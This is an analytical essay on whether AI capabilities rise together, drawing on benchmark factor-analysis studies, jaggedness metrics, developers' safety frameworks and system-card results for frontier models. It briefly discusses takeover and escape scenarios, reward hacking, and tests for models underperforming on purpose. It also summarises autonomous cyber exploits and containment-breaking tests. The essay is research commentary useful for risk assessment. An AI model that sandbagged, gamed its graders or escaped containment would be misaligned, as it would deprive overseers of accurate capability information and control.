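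A failed try can make the next one less likely to succeed. Someone who refuses a bribe may report it, and defenders who detect a break-in may change every password and look for the intruder. If each failure halves the next try's chance of success, model A has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, compared with 74% if the tries were independent. If the first failure gets the system shut down, the chance stays at 36%.

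The outcomes of repeated attempts can also be linked even if the defenders don't react. Suppose 36% of companies have a flaw that model A always finds, and the rest have none. Three attacks on the same company are then no more likely to succeed than one, while three attacks on different companies have a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker that learns from a failure, however, may do better the next time. Attempts to defraud thousands of unconnected people are close to independent, but attempts to steal a model's weights from a single well-guarded laboratory are not, because the second attempt would face people who know about the first.

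## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

A best-of-each composite is nearly right if the same model leads on every test, and badly wrong if each test has a different leader. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers study large tables of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). If models that do well in one column also do well in the others, a model that is good at hacking is probably good at planning too.

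The method comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Psychologists still argue about what his statistic measures, and AI researchers now have a similar argument about language models.

### How closely the scores move together

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated it for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in its methods section) and found a median of 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. So a model's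 rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Test scores are less closely correlated in people than in language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, and found an average correlation of 0.73. They give the human average across varied mental tests as 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Language models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions, which reduces the random error that lowers correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with none for spatial ability, and some overlapped so much that their correlation reached 0.99.

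A wide spread of release dates inflates the correlations between benchmark scores. Suppose that ability in mathematics and ability in persuasion are unrelated, but developers work hard on both, so scores on each test rise by 10 points a year. Each model also scores about 5 points above or below the trend on each test, and its deviation on one test is independent of its deviation on the other. If the models were released evenly over four years, the trend gives the scores a variance of 40²/12, or about 133, and the deviations add 5², or 25. The correlation between the two tests is then 133/(133 + 25), or 0.84. If all the models were released within six months, the trend adds a variance of only about 2, and the correlation is 0.08.

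Real benchmarks differ a lot in the release dates of the models they cover. Epoch AI notes that METR's planning benchmark spans models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. The analysis also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

To correct for the models' ages, researchers fit a line for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its release date, then compare how far each model scores above or below the line. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this method to 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so most of it remained after the correction.

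Model size may explain some of the remaining correlation. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often just proxies for the number of parameters a model has. When Kearns removed the predicted effect of size from the scores on an older leaderboard of open models, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

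Whether to correct for model age and size depends on the question. To learn whether future models will improve at everything, researchers should use the uncorrected correlations, because newer and larger models are in fact better. If one big training run raises every ability, whoever owns the biggest model gets them all. But to learn whether the current model that is best at hacking is also the best at persuasion, researchers should compare models of similar age, because the uncorrected correlations are too high for that purpose.

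### A single general factor

Correlations compare two benchmarks at a time. To summarise a whole table of scores, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it sets aside variation specific to one benchmark. When a single dimension accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor.

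The size of the general factor depends directly on the correlations. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had exactly that correlation, the first component would capture 81% of the variance, and it captured 79%. A large general factor is therefore much the same finding as a high average correlation, not separate evidence that models have one underlying ability.

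Zhu's study is especially useful because its data are recent and include long practical tasks. It used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, and the main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the 12 benchmarks test paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, so they come closest to planning and autonomy. These four did not form a factor of their own. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on the four, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

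Zhu also corrected for release date, and the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, however, the true effect of the correction could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Other data contain signs of a second, weaker dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were relatively good at office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all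 versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

After controlling for overall ability, the models from 2024 and 2025 that were strongest at acting on a computer were not the strongest at mathematics. This is a small piece of evidence, at least for these models, against the assumption that AI capabilities all peak together.

Two of Burnham's choices may hide further unevenness. He took each model's best score on each test across its reasoning settings, so a model's mathematics score might come from long reasoning and its score on another test from a faster setting, though no single setting achieved both. He also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, and so assumed that a model would resemble them on tests it hadn't taken. Zhu avoided both problems by treating each setting separately and using only rows with no missing scores,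 but this left a much smaller table.

### The deep and contingent readings

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work and the scores still rise together.

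Benchmark scores look almost the same whether training on one skill improves the others or developers improve each skill separately. In the example of mathematics and persuasion, the two abilities were unrelated but had a correlation of 0.84 because developers were improving both. Correcting for release date helps only partly, because a company with more money, data and engineers than its rivals can beat the trend on every test, even if training on one skill does nothing for the others.

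The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Language models that learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Burnham treats his second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training might carry over to other tasks.

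A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers had not trained for, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

In a deep world, a developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at persuasion, hacking and planning, whether or not it wants to. In a contingent world, the model improves mostly at what it is trained to do. Hacking would probably still improve along with programming, because the two overlap, but skill at deceiving officials over many months would improve only if someone worked on it. The general factor is therefore good evidence that leading models will be strong at whatever developers value,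 but weaker evidence about abilities that no customer asks for. Even in the contingent world, Burnham expects developers to keep raising all the scores for as long as growth and investment pay for the work.

### Why studies find different numbers of abilities

Studies of this kind have reported between one and eight dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures and settles on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

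| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Dimensions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor and one for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | a general factor and one for each benchmark |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | one |

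Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than a single average benchmark. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second factor had a size of 1.49, which passed Kaiser's threshold of 1. It failed the parallel analysis because random data reached 1.92 about one time in twenty.

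Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variation. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, even random numbers would produce many factors that pass Kaiser's rule. However, they report that their factors stay stable when they change the tasks or models, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

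Researchers also choose whether to let factors correlate. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, which divides any general ability among them. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate. The correlations were 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. A study that reports several factors can therefore be compatible with one that reports a single general factor, just as a person can have separate marks for algebra and geometry and also be good at mathematics.

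The results also depend on which models are studied. An ability that nearly all the models have, or nearly all lack, does not explain any differences between them, so no factor for it will appear. This is one of the main objections to factor analysis from the ADeLe Team, researchers who favour defining abilities in advance. Burnell and colleagues studied models from 2020 to 2023, only some of which had been trained to follow instructions. Models with that training tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain next-word prediction, so the training may have improved one ability while harming the other. This contrast would disappear in a sample where every model had the training.

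Many entries on open leaderboards are slightly altered versions of a few base models, and counting each as independent gives those families too much weight. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac cut their original list of 3,862 models to 591. Hardy and colleagues kept a much larger set and found that who submitted each model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024, as companies began to specialise. On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released over the following six months. On four benchmarks, it explained 64% among models released from September 2024 on. If the trend is real, models are becoming less alike in their strengths, which counts against the assumption that one system would reach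 peak capability in every area at once. But the samples are small, with seven models in each of the first two periods and four in the last.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. When all benchmarks count about equally towards the first component, as they do here, each model's remainders sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal spread, the average correlation must then be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if no ability weakened any other.

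Including human scores can also increase the number of dimensions needed. In 2026 another group extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four dimensions (abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic capability and older question-answering tests) and added human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both people and models correctly. Only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the analysis did not produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

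In that model, a strong skill can make up for a weak one on the same test. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all of its skills at once, which is closer to how a long operation works, but the calculation did not converge. This was probably due more to the sparse data than to how AI systems work. Because of that failure, even the four-dimensional index offers little help in judging how well a system can use several skills together.

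*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, presents a method called ADeLe that assesses models on a list of abilities chosen in advance, rather than counting factors. The list has 18 abilities and types of knowledge, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The researchers rate how much of each a question demands, then work out the level at which a given model starts to fail. These levels make up the model's profile, which does not change when other models join the comparison, because the scales are based on the questions' demands. For 15 models, the profiles predicted fairly well which questions of an unfamiliar kind a model would get right. The study does not show that models have 18 independent abilities, because the researchers chose that number themselves.

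### Why a general factor does not make abilities even

Language models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team calls these two claims inconsistent. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how a model's abilities differ from the usual human pattern. If every model were excellent at chemistry and poor at reading maps, and better models were somewhat better at both, the general factor would be large and every model would be jagged.

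For the same reason, a high correlation does not mean equal levels. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on planning and 70, 80 and 90 on knowledge. The correlation is 1, but none of them can plan well. The scores also don't settle what counts as an equal level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot measure the distance between them. Someone who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Scores on different tests, like those in the TakeOverBench table, do not even share a scale.

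The leader on one test may not lead on another, even if scores on the two are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.73 and scores follow a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above average on the first test will be, on average, 2 × 0.73, or 1.46, standard deviations above average on the second. The spread around that figure is √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68, so 95% of such models will fall between 0.1 and 2.8 standard deviations above average. At that correlation, an outstanding hacker would probably be a good persuader, but it might be barely better than average. A best-of-each composite leaves out this variation and assigns the model the top score on both.

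For threat scenarios, the largest gap in the data is persuasion, which hardly appears in these tables. The closest measures are tests of conversation and the factor for social and ethical judgement in Maimon and colleagues, but judging a social situation well is not the same as changing someone's mind. Testing whether persuasion tracks general ability requires experiments with people, because the correlations between mathematics, coding and reasoning scores do not cover persuasion.

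### Measuring jaggedness

The nine Google DeepMind researchers behind Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness directly. Their jaggedness index starts by comparing a model with people on each task. If x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

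so z is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. To stop a few extreme results from dominating, the researchers clip z at a limit C in both directions. With C = 3, a model ten standard deviations above the average counts as being three above. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N ]

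An index of 0 means that the gap between the model and people is the same on every task, whether the model is much worse than people or much better.

The researchers illustrate the method with two Google models, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | | |
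| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z values. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50 with the researchers' rounding, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The index fell because the newer model improved more at visual puzzles than at mathematics.

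Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it does not show that AI is becoming more even. A single additional task could reverse the result. If Gemini 3 Pro were at the lower limit of −3 on some third task, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19. The mathematics contest also has a maximum of 15 points, which left Gemini 3 Pro almost no room to improve there, so nearly any further progress would have had to come from the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and only 1.57 above it in the puzzles. The human averages also come from different groups, experts for the mathematics and people in general for the puzzles.

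Clipping is also a problem for scenarios about superhuman AI, because it hides differences between scores above the cap of 3 standard deviations. A system 4 standard deviations above people at persuasion and 12 above them at hacking would count as 3 on both, and the index would rate it as perfectly even.

The researchers also leave two hypotheses about danger to future research. One is that a very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out complicated plans in several fields by itself, so it would still depend on people and might be less likely to escape human control. The other is that a rise in a model's floor, the general level below which its abilities do not fall, is a warning sign. They think a higher floor makes it easier for dangerous peaks to develop, and that complex attacks need reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together.

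Both hypotheses are consistent with the fact that a multi-step plan is limited by its weakest step, but only the abilities a plan uses can limit it. Drawing badly, for example, makes a model more jagged without making it worse at breaking into a bank. An index would therefore be informative about a particular scenario only if it covered the capabilities that scenario requires and little else. Morris and colleagues also warn that unevenness can be a risk, because a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and no common sense could cause accidents or be easier to misuse.

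### Will the gaps close?

How much we can infer about future systems from the unevenness of current AI capabilities depends on what causes it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the published version of an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives four reasons to expect the unevenness to last.

AI abilities may advance unevenly because some tasks are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works very well when a computer can tell whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody has a quick way to check a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail. By this reasoning, hacking should advance quickly, since it is easy to tell whether a break-in worked. Long-range planning and political persuasion should advance more slowly. A developer can measure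 whether one conversation changed someone's opinion, but it can hardly run thousands of year-long attempts to win an official's trust.

Toner's next reason is that some jobs need information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer's code is already text, but a colleague who manages the finances at Toner's centre has to know how to use several awkward web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. An AI that tried to take over an organisation from inside would need a lot of this kind of knowledge.

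Opponents also make AI performance uneven. An AI in military use or open to the public faces people trying to trick it, unlike one that a scientist uses in the laboratory. Most takeover scenarios involve such opponents, so benchmark scores from cooperative settings may overstate how well a system would do in them.

Physical work comes last on her list. She points out that many definitions of general AI now cover only cognitive tasks, which leaves out much of what people do. Cognitive and physical work are also hard to separate. Her husband, a chemist, builds and repairs his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI with no hands-on experience could advise him as well as a scientist with decades of it.

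Toner thinks AI could surpass people at most or all things in the long run and be very disruptive well before that. She does not claim that these gaps are permanent, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them matter.

The main counterargument is that AI will close the gaps in its abilities itself. Once AI can do AI research, it can look for its weakest abilities, create training data and tests for them, train a better version and repeat. *AI 2027* describes this process. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked. Automated research would also make Burnham's two worlds less different in practice, because even if every ability needs separate work, a developer would have a large supply of cheap AI researchers to do it.

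Of Toner's reasons, automated research could probably do most about checking and context. It could build simulated companies for a model to practise in and train other models to grade the results, although the model might learn to get good grades without doing the job. Opponents are harder to deal with because they adapt and can use AI too. Physical work would still have to wait for robots and laboratories, and learning to influence people over long periods would have to wait for them to respond.

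The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects the research stage soon. In the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This estimate supports the argument's first claim, that AI can do AI research, more than its second, that the research will even out AI's abilities. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, which leaves a substantial chance that AI will still have important gaps when 2028 begins.

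## Dangerous-capability tests of single models

The benchmark tables behind the general factor contain few tests on hacking and almost none on pathogens. The leading developers run such tests themselves before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Because each card reports one developer's tests of one model in several dangerous domains, system cards are the most direct evidence on whether a single model has every component capability.

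Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set an early pattern for these tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested one family of models, Gemini 1.0, on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and change its own setup). In the persuasion tests, the models talked with paid participants. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but did see early warning signs. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, Google later drew on the cybersecurity tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged that model to be below its thresholds for autonomy and for the kind of reasoning that a deceptive AI would need.

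### Thresholds for each domain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that specifies in advance how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. All three set their thresholds separately for each domain.

OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, with two levels called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, and meeting either one makes a model Critical:

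- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the ability to help make existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from the ability to help make new ones (CB-2). It also has two "autonomy threat models", one for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one for the automation of AI research.

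| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High and Critical | tested, but reported apart from the policy's evaluations | critical level for misuse |
| Biology and chemistry | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 | critical level for misuse |
| AI research | High and Critical | second autonomy threat model | critical level |
| Autonomy and misalignment | no tracked category | first autonomy threat model | exploratory approach |
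| Manipulation | no tracked category since April 2025 | tested, but reported apart from the policy's evaluations | critical level for misuse since September 2025 |

Some of these thresholds already combine several abilities. An AI that carries out a complete attack from a high-level goal has to plan, hack and act alone in the same operation. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines its critical levels as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need.

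Combinations across domains are harder to catch, because a model can score just below several thresholds. Suppose a blackmail operation requires hacking a system and manipulating someone in conversation, the chances of success at each are independent, and a company sets its threshold in each domain at an 80% success rate. A model that succeeds 85% of the time at hacking and 10% at manipulation crosses the hacking threshold but completes the operation 8.5% of the time. A model that succeeds 75% of the time at both crosses neither threshold but completes the operation 56% of the time.

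OpenAI used to combine its separate category ratings into one overall rating for each model. In 2024, it set GPT-4o's overall rating to the model's highest rating in any category. Under that rule, a model rated Medium in one category gets the same overall rating as a model rated Medium in four, so the overall rating doesn't reflect combinations of capabilities.

The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that a model either does or does not cross, and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this approach to misalignment. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the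 company would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm if it had. This kind of argument can account for how abilities combine, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people who make it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that in borderline cases Anthropic collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks most of its decisions are good.

OpenAI also considers how abilities combine along a path to harm. For bioweapons, it looks for bottlenecks, the steps where help would add the most danger, such as having original ideas, designing a new pathogen and getting experiments to work. For cyberattacks, it assesses whole campaigns, because a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several accounts and tools, into a harmful operation.

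### The ratings of current models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, confirmed the rating, and Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, but by the company's own thresholds it was at a different level in each of three domains: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

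The table compares Astra with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Critical; broke into a current browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance | no formal level; 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 |
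| Biology and chemistry | High, not Critical; passed three of four laboratory-skill tests and none of four design tests | below CB-2; 85.1% on a protein-design test |
| AI research | below High; solved 78% of real research bugs | below the threshold |
| Autonomy and misalignment | no rating | risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" |
| Manipulation | no rating | tested on influence campaigns; no formal level |

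The best evidence for Astra's Critical rating comes from two long trials, one on a widely used browser and one on a widely used operating system. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the test build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra found previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full privileges within 12 hours. Both trials also test autonomy, though Astra has no rating for it. The rating depends partly on what counts as a hardened target, since the outside security lab Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in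 its tests.

In biology, OpenAI tests for High with questions about laboratory work. On 322 virology questions, for example, Astra scored 56%, above the 80th-percentile score of 31% among human experts. On a set about errors in published protocols, it scored 41%, below the experts' 54%. OpenAI tests for Critical with four prediction tasks based mostly on unpublished experiments, such as ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them.

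Mythos 5.2's results in biology are also uneven. Anthropic had teams of experts work with the model for 16 hours on difficult scenarios, and most participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. In the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Bioweapon scenarios that assume an AI with expert-level biology usually assume it has all of these skills.

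The ratings for AI research are the most disputed. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research had not been reached. Mowshowitz objects to that decision, citing a METR report from a few days earlier which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic had based its decision for Opus 5.5 partly on the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up. METR's central estimate is just below that level, and its upper estimate is well above it.

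Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise assesses cybersecurity separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also checks whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) describes a newer Google model as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity and long tasks.

The three companies' models are easier to compare on ordinary benchmarks. In the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable or Mythos 5.2 has the top score on nearly every test, including coding, computer use, scientific research and robotics. The exceptions are business workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 53.9% to 51.4%, and one of two measures of office work, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead. This is the strongest evidence in the system cards and launch pages for the joint-peak assumption,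 because one underlying model comes close to the composite. But Anthropic chose the tests, and the comparison is weakest in the dangerous domains. The table has no score for Gemini on either cyber test or on protein design. Only one cyber test has a score for an OpenAI model, and each laboratory's models faced different tasks on that test.

### Uneven gains from one model to the next

A better test of whether abilities rise together is to compare two successive models from one company on the same tests. If a single underlying ability drove everything, a model that was much better at hacking should also be clearly better at biology. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra allow the comparison:

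| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: exploiting flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Cyber: breaking parts of simulated containment systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Cyber: working out what a program does without its source code, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Biology: predicting which virus shells will package properly (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: predicting the effects of protein mutations (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
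| Biology: predicting coronavirus entry into cells (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Biology: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Astra is far ahead of Sol in all the cyber tests and about level with it in three of the four biology tests. Both models are general-purpose, and Astra is also much better at mathematics and computer use, so this is good evidence that one dangerous capability can improve a lot while another hardly improves. This result fits what Burnham called the contingent world, in which each ability takes separate work.

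Other explanations are possible. Noisy laboratory data limit how well any model can predict an experiment, so a better model may not score much higher. Astra also refuses biological questions more often than earlier models did. Astra did improve on some biology tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, asked the models to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This task is largely programming, which suggests that programming skill carries over to the parts of biology that resemble it.

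### A perfect score on old flaws

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack. It contains 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed code, the developers' later fix and a description of the flaw, and it has five attempts at each flaw. It earns partial credit for reaching any of 16 milestones, and full credit if it runs code of its own choosing.

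OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that Astra scored 100.0% on the public version of ExploitBench, but 39.0% on an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Sol scored 78.5% on the public version and 5.5% on the internal one.

OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, the model received a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to run its code. An attacker could do the same to anyone with an outdated browser, but this relies on remembering published flaws, which doesn't help with new ones.

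Part of the drop may come from scoring. A model gets 100% on the public version if it succeeds at least once in five attempts at every flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running arbitrary code. If 39.0% were the success rate of a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in five would be about 92% (1 − 0.61⁵), assuming independent attempts and equally hard flaws. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts would help less than this. Still, memory contributed at most the 61 points between the two scores.

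The public score also understates how much the model improved. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as its predecessor, Sol, on the old flaws and about seven times as high on the new ones. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the public test could not show most of Astra's lead. Someone building a best-of-each composite from the public leaderboard would therefore overestimate the skill and underestimate how fast it is growing.

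The lower figure is not reassuring either, because Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during the newer test and used them in its attacks. On ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit and requires the model to use the intended flaw, Astra scored 42.4%.

### One name, several versions

Testing the same model in every domain avoids the main fault of a composite that combines the best result in each domain from different models. But tests said to cover the same model often use different versions of it, with different tools.

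For the harder biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of Astra, which isn't trained to refuse dangerous requests, and reported the better result. The standard version scored higher on predicting mutations (0.40 against 0.35), and the helpful-only version on predicting cell entry (0.45 against 0.42). SecureBio worked with two pre-release versions. In cybersecurity, Astra had 64 helpers and used the highest reasoning setting for the browser trial, but it had no internet connection for ExploitGym. In one test of AI research, it had a single GPU and five hours. As in Burnham's analysis, each score on OpenAI's launch page is the model's highest at any level of reasoning effort.

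A system card therefore also combines the best results from different configurations of a model, though on a small scale. The resulting error is minor in biology, because the two versions of Astra differ by only a few hundredths of a point, but it could be larger across domains. Nobody has shown that a single configuration of Astra, with one set of tools and one budget, would reproduce all of its best results.

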